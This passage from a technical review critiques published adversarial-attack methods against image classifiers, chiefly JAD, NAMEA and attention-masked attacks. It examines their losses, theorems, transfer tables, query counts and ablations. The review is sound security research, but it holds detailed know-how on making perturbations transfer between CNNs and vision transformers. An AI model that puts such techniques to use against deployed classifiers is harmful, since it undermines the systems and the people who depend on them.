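Li and colleagues call the sum a Bhattacharyya coefficient, a standard measure of the overlap between two distributions. But that coefficient is $\sum_i\sqrt{\tilde M_i\tilde A_i}$, and their sum omits the square root, so the loss rewards something else. The table shows both versions for $\tilde A=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$.

| $\tilde M$ | Published loss | Loss with the square root |
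|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an exact match | 0.62 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0), all on the first cell | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), evenly spread | 0.67 | 0.02 |

The published sum is a weighted average of the entries of $\tilde A$, so the loss is lowest when all of $\tilde M$ sits on the highest entry, whereas the true coefficient is highest when $\tilde M$ matches $\tilde A$. The published loss also can vary very little on a large grid. If the highest of several hundred entries of $\tilde A$ is 0.01, the loss always lies between 0.99 and 1, and it will have little influence unless $\lambda_{\text{pert}}$ is large.

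A more basic problem is that $|\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon|$ does not measure the adversarial perturbation. Here $\varepsilon$ is the random noise added during training, so $\tilde M$ shows where the generator denoises badly. Lowering this loss moves the errors towards attended positions, where the generator would then reproduce the adversarial latents less accurately than elsewhere. The term doesn't include the change an attacker cares about, $z^{\text{adv}}-z$, where $z=E(x)$ is the clean latent.

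### The region loss

The difference does appear in the third term. It uses the weights $W=1-A^T$, which are high where the joint map is low:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=\big\|(z^{\text{adv}}-z)\odot W\big\|_1 .$$

This term is meant to discourage changes to the background. But as Li and colleagues define them, $z^{\text{adv}}$ and $z$ are the encodings of two training images that exist before the generator's training begins. Neither depends on the generator's weights, so the term adds a constant to the objective and has no effect on training. The term would work if $z^{\text{adv}}$ were the generator's own output, and the code may well use that instead.

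If the code follows the equations, one of the three attention terms has no effect, a second guides the denoising errors, and only the cosine loss makes the generator attend to the regions in the joint map.

### The two theorems

Li and colleagues support the design with two theorems. The first compares a perturbation $\delta$ from a generator with joint guidance to a perturbation $\delta_{\text{single}}$ from one with guidance from a single network. It states that

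$$\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1(f_{\text{CNN}}(x+\delta)\ne y)+\mathbf 1(f_{\text{ViT}}(x+\delta)\ne y)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1(f_{\text{CNN}}(x+\delta_{\text{single}})\ne y)+\mathbf 1(f_{\text{ViT}}(x+\delta_{\text{single}})\ne y)\big].$$

In words, the claim is that joint guidance fools the two networks at least as often in total. The proof begins with the "observation" that the joint map identifies regions where both networks are highly sensitive and their gradients align. The next steps are that the generator learns to concentrate perturbations there and that this improves transfer. The first and last steps assume what needed proof, namely that the map finds shared weaknesses and that aiming at them fools more networks, and no step derives a wrong label from an attention map.

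The theorem also places no conditions on the networks, so one counterexample refutes it. Suppose both maps are zero except at two patches, $p$ and $q$. The CNN's map gives $p$ a score of 0.8 and $q$ a score of 1.0, and the ViT's map gives $p$ 1.0 and $q$ 0.2. The fusion rule assigns weights of 0.6 to the CNN and 0.4 to the ViT, so the joint map gives $p$ 0.88 and $q$ 0.68. Assume each generator concentrates its perturbation on the patch with the highest score, and let the gradients of the two networks have the same signs at $q$ and opposite signs at $p$. A generator guided by the CNN alone then concentrates on $q$, where one perturbation can fool both networks. A jointly guided generator concentrates on $p$, where any change that raises one network's loss lowers the other's, so its perturbation fools at most one network.

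According to the second theorem, as the cosine loss approaches zero, the generator's attention becomes proportional to the joint map, and the perturbation becomes strongest in the regions that both networks attend to. The first half only restates what a cosine of one means. The proof of the second half relies on the claim that the size of the perturbation at each position is proportional to the generator's attention there, which nothing in a U-Net guarantees.

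Another claim in the proof is that the fusion rule puts at least as much of the joint map's energy (its sum of squares) on regions both networks attend to as on regions only one attends to. This fails when the two maps don't overlap, because all the energy is then on unshared regions. Even where the claim holds, a generator that reproduces the joint map exactly will also reproduce its unshared regions.

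### Running the attack

JAD uses no attention map when it attacks an image. Li and colleagues tried adding attention guidance at this stage, but dropped it after maps from a different architecture made attacks less successful in some configurations. Attention can therefore affect the attack only through what the generator learned in training.

It's unclear how much the generator contributes. In the written description, the attack starts from random noise, and at every diffusion step the generator produces several candidate latents. The attack decodes them, keeps the one that does best against the target model, and then adjusts that latent one channel at a time. The pseudo-code instead encodes the clean image, adds noise, and repeatedly improves a perturbation of the latent using surrogate models until the target model gives a wrong label. It lists the trained generator as an input but never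 uses it. If the experiments followed the pseudo-code, the attention losses could not have affected the results.

JAD's pseudo-code limits the change to the latent to 16/255 but does not limit the change to the pixels, which can be much larger. For example, if a pixel's value rises by two units for each unit increase in any of four latent numbers, raising all four by 16/255 raises the pixel by 128/255. The limit also excludes the noise that the attack adds to the latent at the start, and encoding and decoding an image already alters it slightly. CDMA's pseudo-code clips the difference from the clean image in pixel space, as gradient-sign attacks do. Unless JAD's code has a similar step, some of its images may exceed the budget imposed on the attacks it is compared with, a problem it would share with the *Latent Transfer Attack* results.

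### The transfer table

Li and colleagues compared JAD with five attacks that have no attention loss. L2T and ATT appeared earlier; SIA applies different transformations to different blocks of the image, and SSA randomly alters its frequencies. The fifth, MuMoDIG, comes from Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*. It averages gradients along several paths that lead to the image from darker, simplified copies of it. These are the success rates for the strongest attacks with VGG-16 as the surrogate, in percent:

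| Attack from VGG-16 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | DeiT-B | Swin-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 99.3 | 66.6 | 82.7 | 41.8 | 64.9 | 45.9 |
| L2T | 99.2 | 85.9 | 92.6 | 55.5 | 74.5 | 61.3 |
| MuMoDIG | 99.7 | 85.7 | 93.7 | 56.0 | 74.3 | 61.5 |
| JAD | 99.3 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 78.1 |

JAD fooled DeiT-B 76.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the best rival, and its lead on the other two transformers was 14 to 17 percentage points. On the CNNs it had no lead. Its average there was 92.3%, slightly below L2T and MuMoDIG. (The published average of 92.79% does not match the individual results.)

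These gains on transformers are large, but JAD's training examples and attention maps came from both VGG-16 and ViT-B, while the other methods in these rows used only VGG-16. DeiT-B and ViT-S are both closely related to ViT-B, so learning from a ViT could explain the whole advantage, even if the attention losses contributed nothing.

The same table shows how much access to a ViT helps. With ViT-B as the surrogate, four of the five rival methods fooled DeiT-B 79.8% to 93.5% of the time, compared with 76.3% for JAD. Across all six target models, L2T averaged 87.5% with ViT-B as the surrogate, while JAD averaged 86.7% in the VGG-16 rows. Ren and colleagues found a similar effect in their own tests of MuMoDIG, which fooled ViT-B 43.5% of the time with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and 83.8% of the time with DeiT-T, a very small transformer.

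The results for the other surrogates also fit this explanation. The next table gives average success rates in percent, recalculated without the surrogate itself. "Best rival" is the other attack with the highest average on that group of targets.

| Surrogate | JAD on CNNs | Best rival on CNNs | JAD on transformers | Best rival on transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 92.3 | 93.0 | 81.1 | 63.9 |
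| ResNet-50 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 91.2 | 77.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.9 | 95.3 | 82.9 | 79.2 |
| ViT-B | 89.3 | 85.3 | 92.9 | 93.7 |
| ViT-S | 87.6 | 86.9 | 83.8 | 90.3 |
| DeiT-B | 91.9 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 92.7 |

When the surrogate and target came from different families, JAD did better than its rivals in every row. When they came from the same family, it was behind in four rows and ahead by less than one point in the other two. Either the second source network of the other kind or the shared attention could explain this pattern, and the table can't separate their effects.

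The size of JAD's lead depends heavily on the surrogate. MuMoDIG's success on DeiT-B rose from 56.0% with VGG-16 to 75.4% with DenseNet-121, while JAD's rose only from 76.3% to 79.6%. VGG-16 seems to be a poor surrogate for attacks on transformers, which makes JAD's lead with it unusually large. JAD is probably less affected because its training data came from VGG-16 and ViT-B throughout, according to Li and colleagues. They do not explain what role the surrogate listed for each result plays in JAD.

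A fair experiment would train four generators, using either VGG-16 alone or VGG-16 and ViT-B together, each with and without the attention losses. The competing methods would also need to attack both networks together. Without these comparisons, it is hard to tell how much of the 20-point lead on DeiT-B comes from the attention losses.

### Irregularities in the table

JAD's six results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate are 92.11%, 86.84%, 100%, 89.47%, 97.37% and 86.84%. These match 35, 33, 38, 34, 37 and 33 images out of 38, which suggests a sample of 38 images. A sample of 76 would also fit, but only if all six counts were even. With 38 images, each image is worth 2.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the 89.5% on DeiT-B runs from about 76% to 96%. JAD probably beat MuMoDIG's 73.4% on DeiT-B, but its lead on ViT-S (86.8% against 77.7%) could be due to chance.

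Five of the six SIA results for ResNet-50 are identical to those for VGG-16 to two decimal places, and the sixth differs by 0.2 points. This is almost certainly a copying error, and the ResNet-50 row is more likely to be the wrong one. In the February benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues measured 83.1% for SIA from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 and 83.6% to Swin, whereas the JAD table has 66.6% and 64.9%. For L2T from the same surrogate, the two studies differ by at most about six points on these targets.

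Some of the published averages include the surrogate's own score, which the table lists as 100%. With ViT-S as the surrogate, JAD's overall average includes this score but its rivals' averages do not, so JAD appears to rank first with 88.4%. Without the surrogate's score, JAD's average falls to 86.1%, behind L2T (87.8%) and MuMoDIG (86.3%). With DenseNet-121, a similar inconsistency favours L2T over JAD.

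*IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* accepted the journal version by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) after peer review. Its abstract differs from the September 2025 preprint's by one added word. The abstract still attributes JAD's transfer to regions that are "commonly sensitive across architectures", and it contains no numbers that would correct the transfer table or separate the effect of attention from the effect of the second network.

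### Results that query the target model

In most of their experiments, Li and colleagues allowed JAD up to 1,000 queries to the target model for each image. The attack can try again after a failure, so these results don't measure transfer. The next table compares JAD with MCG-Attack, an earlier query attack, on ImageNet. It gives success rates in percent, with the average number of queries in brackets.

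| Target model | JAD, untargeted | MCG-Attack, untargeted | JAD, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100.0 (3.3) | 96.7 (32.0) | 93.7 (2.4) |
| DenseNet-169 | 97.6 (3.7) | 94.6 (60.9) | 93.7 (2.1) |
| Inception v3 | 98.1 (3.0) | 92.0 (74.0) | 93.7 (3.7) |
| Swin-T | 95.3 (16.7) | 85.4 (157.6) | 57.1 (27.2) |
| ViT-S | 96.3 (15.8) | 90.6 (83.9) | 48.7 (15.2) |
| DeiT-B | 97.2 (1.0) | 67.6 (144.4) | 47.1 (11.5) |

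JAD's untargeted attacks succeeded almost equally often on CNNs and transformers. Its targeted attacks succeeded about 94% of the time on CNNs but 47% to 57% of the time on transformers, so a ViT teacher and a joint attention map did not close the gap for targeted attacks.

The query counts look too low. According to the written description, JAD tests each candidate on the target model, and the researchers used five candidates per round. An attack that succeeds in the first round then needs at least five queries, so an average of 1.0 on DeiT-B is possible only if the figures count rounds rather than queries. Multiplied by five, JAD's untargeted figures would still be lower than MCG-Attack's on every target, though only narrowly on ViT-S (79 against 84). The channel-by-channel search would add more queries.

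In a test against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, letting JAD choose among five candidates instead of using just one raised its success rate from 72.86% to 92.86%. These percentages match 51 and 65 images out of 70, another small sample. Li and colleagues write that they stop an attack once the target model misclassifies the image, and they describe no separate procedure for the transfer tests. If JAD could also use the target's outputs in those tests, part of its lead in the transfer table came from extra attempts.

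CDMA is the closest thing to a version of JAD without attention. Li and colleagues left it out of the ImageNet results because training it fully would have taken too long, but they ran it on the CIFAR datasets with VGG-16 as its only source network. On CIFAR-10, JAD's untargeted success rate was about three percentage points higher than CDMA's on each of the three transformers (for example, 95.2% against 92.1% on ViT-S). It was at most 0.1 points higher on any CNN, and 1.1 points lower on Inception v3.

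The targeted results on CIFAR-10 differ more. JAD led CDMA by 19.5 points on ViT-S and 13.4 on DeiT-B, but by only 2.4 on Swin-T and 0.2 to 3.3 on the CNNs. Its largest leads were on the two models most similar to ViT-B, which JAD had learned from and CDMA had not.

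## What happens when the attention constraint is tightened

JAD and AMGAA both allow changes anywhere in the image. An attacker could instead forbid changes outside the attended region, or penalize them more and more heavily. The attention map would then have more influence, but the attack would have fewer pixels to work with.

### Which pixels a mask should remove

The linear approximation shows when a mask can help. Let $g$ and $h$ again be the loss gradients of the surrogate and the target model. If a mask lets only the pixels in a set $S$ change, a sign attack raises the two losses by

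$$\text{surrogate: } \epsilon\sum_{i\in S}|g_i|,\qquad \text{target: } \epsilon\sum_{i\in S}h_i\operatorname{sign}(g_i).$$

No term in the first sum is negative, so removing pixels cannot raise the gain on the surrogate. Terms in the second sum are negative where the two gradients have opposite signs. A mask therefore raises the gain on the target only if the second-sum terms for the pixels it removes add up to a negative number.

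In the earlier four-pixel example, $g=(3,-2,1,-1)$ and $h=(1,-1,-0.5,0.5)$, so the gradients agree at pixels 1 and 2 and disagree at pixels 3 and 4.

| Pixels free to change | Gain on the surrogate | Gain on the target |
|---|---|---|
| All four | $7\epsilon$ | $1.0\epsilon$ |
| 1 and 2 | $5\epsilon$ | $2.0\epsilon$ |
| 1 and 3 | $4\epsilon$ | $0.5\epsilon$ |
| 3 and 4 | $2\epsilon$ | $-1.0\epsilon$ |

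Of the six possible pairs, only pixels 1 and 2 give a larger gain on the target than using no mask. A mask that picks half the pixels at random gains $0.5\epsilon$ on average, half the unmasked gain. An attention map has to select pixels much better than chance to beat using no mask, and it contains no gradient signs. It could still help if the two networks' gradients agreed more often on the object than in the background.

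*AMGAA* gives a different reason for its choice of patches, writing that it "allows the limited perturbation budget to focus on decision-sensitive patches". But under a per-pixel budget, every pixel on the object can already change by 16/255, however much the background changes. Changing the background less would leave room for a larger change to the object only if the limit were on the total length of the perturbation. AMGAA's 16 patches cover 8.2% of the image. If the perturbation were confined to them, and the surrogate's gradient there averaged three times its value over the whole image, the attack would keep only about a quarter of its first-order gain on the surrogate.

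### Hard masks and soft penalties

A hard mask forbids changes to some pixels completely. A soft penalty allows them at a cost. Suppose the attacker gives each pixel a cost $w_i$, high where attention is low, and maximizes

$$\sum_i g_i\delta_i-\lambda\sum_i w_i|\delta_i|,\qquad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon .$$

The best choice is to change pixel $i$ by the full budget if $|g_i|>\lambda w_i$ and to leave it unchanged if $|g_i|<\lambda w_i$. A background pixel can still change if the surrogate's gradient there is large enough. As the guidance weight $\lambda$ grows, fewer pixels change.

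Let the attention values of the four pixels be 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and let each cost be one minus the attention.

| $\lambda$ | Pixels that change | Gain on the surrogate | Gain on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all four | $7\epsilon$ | $1.0\epsilon$ |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | $5\epsilon$ | $2.0\epsilon$ |
| 12 | 1 | $3\epsilon$ | $1.0\epsilon$ |
| 40 | none | 0 | 0 |

As the weight increases, the gain on the surrogate falls steadily, while the gain on the target rises and then falls. A moderate weight can be best, but only because attention in this map happens to be high at the pixels where the gradients agree. If the attention values were 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, a weight of 4 would leave only pixels 3 and 4 perturbed, and the perturbation would lower the target's loss.

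Multiplying the gradient by a soft map is a different operation and, as with Season's mask, may have no effect on a sign step.

### A mask based on the gradients themselves

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, came close to testing this argument directly. Their attack, AdaEA, uses several surrogates and skips pixels where the surrogates' gradients disagree. At each pixel, it treats the three colour entries of each surrogate's gradient as a vector and averages the cosines between these vectors. If the average is at or below a threshold $\eta$, the attack skips that pixel for the current step.

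They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and four surrogates: ResNet-18, Inception v3, ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny. Adding it to a plain attack on all four raised average success from 30.0% to 38.3% on other CNNs and from 23.9% to 47.6% on other transformers. A mask can therefore greatly improve transfer when it removes the right pixels. The large gain on transformers may mean that the CNNs' gradients had dominated at pixels where the two kinds of model disagreed, since the combined gradient follows the larger one.

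With ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny as the only surrogates, the researchers also made the filter stricter by raising $\eta$. Success rose on transformers and fell slightly on CNNs. The overall average peaked at $\eta=-0.3$, which still keeps pixels where the two gradients mildly disagree. If the gradients pointed in unrelated directions at every pixel, this threshold would remove about 35% of the pixels, because the cosine between random directions in three dimensions is spread evenly from −1 to 1.

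The benefit was smaller on ImageNet. The complete method, which also reweights the surrogates, gained about 5 points there on transformers and 1 on CNNs. The attacks with this filter had gradients from both families, except in a few runs with surrogates from only one. An attacker with only a CNN can't compute where its gradient disagrees with a ViT's, and would have to use an attention map instead, which may not give similar information.

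### JAD with less of the image open

Li and colleagues varied the share of the image that could be perturbed while they trained JAD's generator on CIFAR-10. In one run, they gradually reduced this share from 100% to zero.

| Share of the image open in training | Success (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.9 | 2.9 |
| 75% | 76.2 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 74.5 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 59.3 | 11.3 |
| 0% | 32.8 | 16.0 |
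| Falling from 100% to 0% | 88.3 | 2.1 |

With a fixed mask, success fell at every step as the mask tightened, slowly until half the image was open and sharply after that. With the mask fully closed, the attack still succeeded on 32.8% of images, because the mask applied only in training and the attack could still search the whole image using the target's outputs. Leaving the whole image open raised success 48 points above this baseline. A half-open mask kept 87% of that gain, and a quarter-open mask kept 55%.

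Those shares are larger than the area left open. The mask may have kept the more useful pixels, but a random mask might have done equally well, because attack success can level off while the loss is still rising. Li and colleagues neither explain how they chose the area to leave open nor compare their mask with a random one.

The schedule's result is harder to explain if masking simply weakens the attack. The schedule ended with the whole image closed, yet it beat the run that left everything open by more than seven points. Li and colleagues think that gradual tightening teaches the generator to make perturbations that are effective and less visible. The gain could also come from the variety of mask sizes alone, which may reduce overfitting. Training with the same sizes in random order would distinguish between the two explanations.

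The set-up also seems to differ from the one in JAD's main experiments, where untargeted success on CIFAR-10 ranged from 93.6% to 99.8% across six target models, all above the best figure here. None of these figures is a transfer rate, because the attack queried the target.

### The guidance weight

In a second ablation, Li and colleagues trained JAD with attention-loss weights of 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 and attacked a VGG and a ViT. On both models, the attack success rate dipped as the weight rose from 0 to 1 and peaked at 5. At 10 and 20, it fell steadily on the ViT, while on the VGG it fluctuated but was generally lower. They conclude that moderate guidance works best and that strong guidance restricts the perturbation too much.

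The shape resembles that of the four-pixel example, apart from the dip. A small penalty can do harm if it first removes pixels that were helping, but it is odd that a weight of 1 hurts both networks while a weight of 5 helps both. Random differences between training runs could produce this pattern, and Li and colleagues report no repeated runs.

The cause may also differ from the one they suggest. As published, JAD's attention losses don't limit where the perturbation can go. They compete with the denoising loss, so a weight of 20 could weaken the attack by making the generator worse at its main task.

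VGG and ViT are also the families of JAD's two teachers, so the ablation does not measure transfer to an unseen family. A weight that works well on these two may not be the best one for another family, such as Swin.

An attention term can reduce success rates far more in an attack on single images. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* applied the 2020 Grad-CAM attack of Wu, Su and colleagues to four transformer surrogates. The attack's success rate averaged 2.6% on transformers and 2.5% on standard CNNs, compared with 26.2% and 14.2% for the plain iterative attack. The researchers attribute the low rates to discriminative regions that vary from one ViT to another.

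That could explain why the attention term didn't help, but it hardly explains why the attack did so much worse than one without the term. The attack kept its original settings, which its inventors chose for CNNs. On a ViT, the attention term may have outweighed the classification loss, which is what pushes the image towards a wrong label.

### A map from the wrong architecture

When Li and colleagues used attention maps during the attack itself, a map from the other family sometimes lowered success. In some experiments, an unguided attack beat some of the guided ones. Li and colleagues give no figures and do not say which direction suffered more, although the masking tests by Jiang and colleagues suggest that a transformer's map would work less well for a CNN than a CNN's map would for a transformer.

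Their explanation is that the map didn't match the regions the target relied on, so the generator overfitted to the teacher. This is hard to reconcile with JAD's premise that both families are sensitive in the same regions. A black-box attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture also can't match the map to it.

The result doesn't prove that the maps were mismatched. Any restriction removes pixels, and most would lower success even if the map were a reasonable guide to the object. Li and colleagues could have tested their explanation by comparing three restrictions of equal size: one from the other family's map, one from the target's own map and one chosen at random.

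### Masks tested on both CNNs and transformers

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) provides a cleaner test. It introduces DiffAttack, which alters an image's latent in Stable Diffusion and sets no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. In an appendix, the researchers tried to confine the changes to the object, using a map of how strongly each position responds to the correct class name inside Stable Diffusion. A hard mask kept changes only where the map exceeded half its maximum, and a soft mask multiplied the change at each position by the map's value, scaled to a maximum of 1.

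The next table gives the accuracy of the attacked networks in percent, averaged by family, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The last column gives FID, which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of real photographs. Lower FID means more natural images.

| Images | Inception v3 | Four other CNNs | Four transformers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
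| Clean | 80.5 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack, no mask | 13.9 | 61.9 | 73.3 | 62.3 |
| DiffAttack, hard mask | 17.8 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| DiffAttack, soft mask | 18.4 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 58.8 |

Both masks made the attack weaker on all eight of these targets. With the hard mask, DiffAttack kept 64% of its effect on the CNNs and 62% on the transformers, so confining the change to the object did not narrow the gap between the families. The surrogate's accuracy rose by only about four points. An attack usually has a stronger effect on the surrogate than it needs to succeed, whereas a transferred perturbation may barely succeed even without a mask.

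The researchers suggest that the masks weaken the attack because classifiers also use the background. The smaller area alone could explain the effect, and again there is no random mask for comparison. The soft mask also reduces the change on most of the object, since only the map's peak has a value of 1. This may be why it weakened the attack more than the hard mask did.

AMGAA's sweep over the number of selected patches looks more favourable to tight selection. On CIFAR-10, average targeted success rose from 28.4% with one patch to 39.0% with the usual 16, and adding more patches made almost no difference. But even the one-patch version could perturb the whole image. The six-model average also includes the surrogate, and a drop of about 64 points on that model alone would account for the entire gap between one patch and 16.

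*AMGAA* varies how strongly the generator mixes in attention-weighted features of the target-class image, but it does not vary the guidance weight. Success rose from 34.0% at a strength of 0.1 to 39.0% at 0.3 and declined at 0.5 and 1.0. A higher strength adds more of those features without making the attention more selective, so this peak is weak evidence of how tight a constraint should be.

Random masks can improve transfer if they keep changing. PatchOut, from *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, changes only a new random set of patches at each of ten steps. It also leaves the rest of the perturbation out of the surrogate's input during that step, so each part has to work without the others. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, PatchOut raised the success rate from 27.0% to 34.9% on transformers and from 10.6% to 12.6% on standard CNNs.

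PatchOut worked best against transformer targets with 130 of the 196 patches per step. Almost every patch then changes at some point, and each is used in six to seven steps on average. With 10 patches per step, about 59% of the image never changes, and the attack becomes weak. PatchOut's gain therefore comes from varying the mask rather than choosing a good location, and a fixed attention mask would not provide it.

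### What a constraint buys in visibility

A tighter constraint may help mainly by making the perturbation harder for people to notice. DiffAttack's masks are the clearest example. Its images had an FID 4.5 above that of clean images when it used no mask, 1.3 above with the hard mask and 1.0 above with the soft mask. The hard mask tended to leave blocky marks, however. Li and colleagues write that large open regions make JAD's images less stealthy, but they did not measure visibility in their mask ablation.

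Other restrictions on DiffAttack also weaken its transfer. Its structure controls limit how far Stable Diffusion may rebuild the image, and they use the generator's self-attention maps to preserve texture. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, removing these controls raised FID from 63.9 to 96.2. Accuracy fell by another 6.5 points on four other CNNs and by 16.5 points on four transformers. The controls therefore weakened transfer from the CNN to transformers much more than transfer to other CNNs.

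A perturbation's visibility also depends on how it is measured. In tests by Shaar and colleagues with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack scored far better than six other attacks on FID and on LPIPS, which compares two images using a network's features, but it scored worst on PSNR, which depends only on the size of the pixel changes. Its changes were larger but apparently looked more natural.

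A lower visibility score can also reflect a weaker attack. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, argue that the apparent conflict between transfer and low visibility comes from comparing attacks at one fixed budget. At 16/255, strong attacks push many pixels to the edge of the budget and leave visible speckle, but they can reach a given success rate with a smaller budget. When Dai and colleagues varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger ones were less visible on almost every measure.

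An attention mask should have to pass the same test. Suppose a masked attack at 16/255 and an unmasked one at 10/255 both fool a ViT on 40% of images. The mask is useful only if the masked images look better than the unmasked ones. The DiffAttack appendix does not make this comparison, and its remedy for badly distorted images is to weaken the whole attack instead of using a mask.

Dai and colleagues' own method, ST, makes the perturbation less visible without using a map. It penalizes the largest change to any pixel, and its correction builds up where the changes are already largest. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, ST lowered the momentum attack's LPIPS by 31% while keeping the success rate competitive. At equal, high success rates, images from the strongest versions of ST also looked better than those from three attacks designed for stealth. Those success rates are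 averages over four transformers, three CNNs and the surrogate, so they don't show whether ST preserves transfer to transformers specifically.

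## Attacks that use unattended areas or skip the attention layers

Some attacks do the reverse of attention guidance. NAMEA, which Zou and colleagues published in November 2025, looks for useful gradients in image regions that get little attention from its surrogate models. Other attacks drop or weaken the gradients that pass through a ViT's attention layers. Because these attacks select paths through the network rather than regions of the image, success with one approach is only weak evidence that the other will work.

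### How NAMEA combines two gradients

NAMEA's four small surrogates are two CNNs (ResNet-18 and Inception v3) and two transformers (ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny). With a budget of 8/255, it takes ten steps of 0.8/255. To find the direction of each step, it makes two temporary copies of the current image and runs 16 rounds on them. Each round uses one surrogate, and every group of four rounds uses all four in random order.

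In each round, NAMEA first makes an ordinary gradient pass on one copy, $x_{\text{tr}}$, and moves it a step in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. This pass uses the whole image, since its formulas contain no attention map or mask, although Zou and colleagues call it "attention meta-training" and describe it as based on the attended areas.

The other pass does use a map. NAMEA computes the surrogate's Grad-CAM map $H$ for the correct class, sets a mask $M$ to 1 where $H\ge 0.6$ and to 0 elsewhere, and fills the masked area of the second copy with random noise $\xi$:

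$$x_{\text{te}}\leftarrow (1-M)\odot x_{\text{te}}+M\odot\xi .$$

The surrogate now has to classify the image from what is left. NAMEA computes the gradient and moves this copy a step too. It then clips every pixel to within 8/255 of its value in the original image, so the noise doesn't build up from round to round.

After the last round, NAMEA adds the two gradients, leaving out the part of the second that falls on the noise:

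$$g=g_{\text{tr}}+(1-M)\odot g_{\text{te}} .$$

By these formulas, both gradients come from the surrogate in the last round. The other surrogates matter because they have already moved the copies.

The sum can change the direction of an unattended pixel's step but not its size. Suppose there are one attended pixel and two unattended ones, with $g_{\text{tr}}=(0.4,\,0.1,\,0.3)$ and $g_{\text{te}}=(-0.9,\,-0.2,\,-0.1)$. The sum is $(0.4,\,-0.1,\,0.2)$, so the masked pass reverses only the second pixel's step, and all three pixels still move by a full step. NAMEA therefore perturbs the object as much as the background. Season's low-saliency mask, by contrast, was meant to shift fine noise away from the object.

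### NAMEA's results and ablations

Zou and colleagues tested nine transformers and eight CNNs, none of which served as a surrogate. The table gives average success rates, in percent, for NAMEA and for SMER, an earlier attack that adjusts the weights of the same four surrogates as it runs.

| Base attack | SMER on ViTs | NAMEA on ViTs | SMER on CNNs | NAMEA on CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 32.6 | 46.7 | 38.7 | 51.0 |
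| Momentum | 48.4 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 63.2 |
| Momentum with random resizing | 72.1 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 83.7 |

NAMEA leads by 12 to 14 percentage points with the basic iterative attack, but by about 5 with the strongest base attack. Momentum and random resizing probably supply some of the same benefit as the masked pass. The surrogates include both families, so these results do not measure transfer from one family to the other.

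In the ablations, dropping the masked pass lowered average success by 9.2 points, and dropping the ordinary pass lowered it by 7.4. Without the ordinary pass, the attack perturbs only unattended pixels at each step, although the mask changes between steps. This version did slightly better than the ordinary pass alone, but the difference may not be due to location, because NAMEA rescales gradients inside the surrogates only during the masked pass, and removing that rescaling lowered success by about 2 points. Using both gradients worked best, so the result supports attacking unattended areas in addition to attended ones, rather than instead of them.

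Zou and colleagues also tried giving the surrogate other areas in the second pass. Unattended areas gave much higher success than attended areas or random 56-by-56-pixel patches. But the three versions probably differed in how much of the image the surrogate could use. A patch that size covers 6% of a 224-pixel image, and the area where a Grad-CAM map exceeds 0.6 is often small, while the unattended area is most of the image. The versions also differed in whether they masked the gradient before adding it. A cleaner control would put noise over a random area of the same size as the attended one.

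Two other results suggest that the mask matters. Attack success peaked at a threshold of 0.6 and fell when the mask grew or shrank. NAMEA also did worse when random shuffling and rotation of image blocks replaced the masking. That replacement also gives the surrogate a second, altered copy of the image, so the gain is unlikely to come only from computing more gradients.

### NAMEA with fewer kinds of surrogate

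NAMEA is based on the assumption that ViTs rely on the areas that CNNs neglect. If so, an attacker with only CNNs as surrogates should gain a lot on ViTs by using the CNNs' unattended areas. Zou and colleagues varied the surrogates, so their results allow a rough test of this prediction. The next table compares NAMEA with AdaEA, the attack that skips pixels where the surrogates disagree. Both use I-FGSM as the base attack, and the figures are again average success rates in percent.

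| Surrogates | AdaEA on ViTs | NAMEA on ViTs | AdaEA on CNNs | NAMEA on CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs only | 11.3 | 13.4 | 36.1 | 41.8 |
| Two CNNs, one ViT | 20.7 | 28.4 | 36.5 | 43.3 |
| One CNN, two ViTs | 27.5 | 37.9 | 34.8 | 41.8 |
| Two CNNs, two ViTs | 30.8 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 51.0 |

With only CNNs as surrogates, NAMEA led AdaEA by 2 points on ViTs and by almost 6 on CNNs. The relative gains were similar, at 19% and 16%, so using the unattended areas of CNNs did not particularly help transfer to ViTs. NAMEA's lead on ViTs grew as ViTs were added to the surrogates. The masked pass seems to help an attack make better use of its surrogates, perhaps by revealing other evidence they rely on, but it does not make up for leaving out an architecture family.

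With only transformers as surrogates, NAMEA succeeded 41.1% of the time on transformers and 26.6% on CNNs. The gap is 14.5 points, although Zou and colleagues see "no stark difference" between these results. With CNN surrogates the gap is larger, at 28.4 points, which fits the usual finding that ViTs are the better surrogates.

### Skipping the gradient through the attention weights

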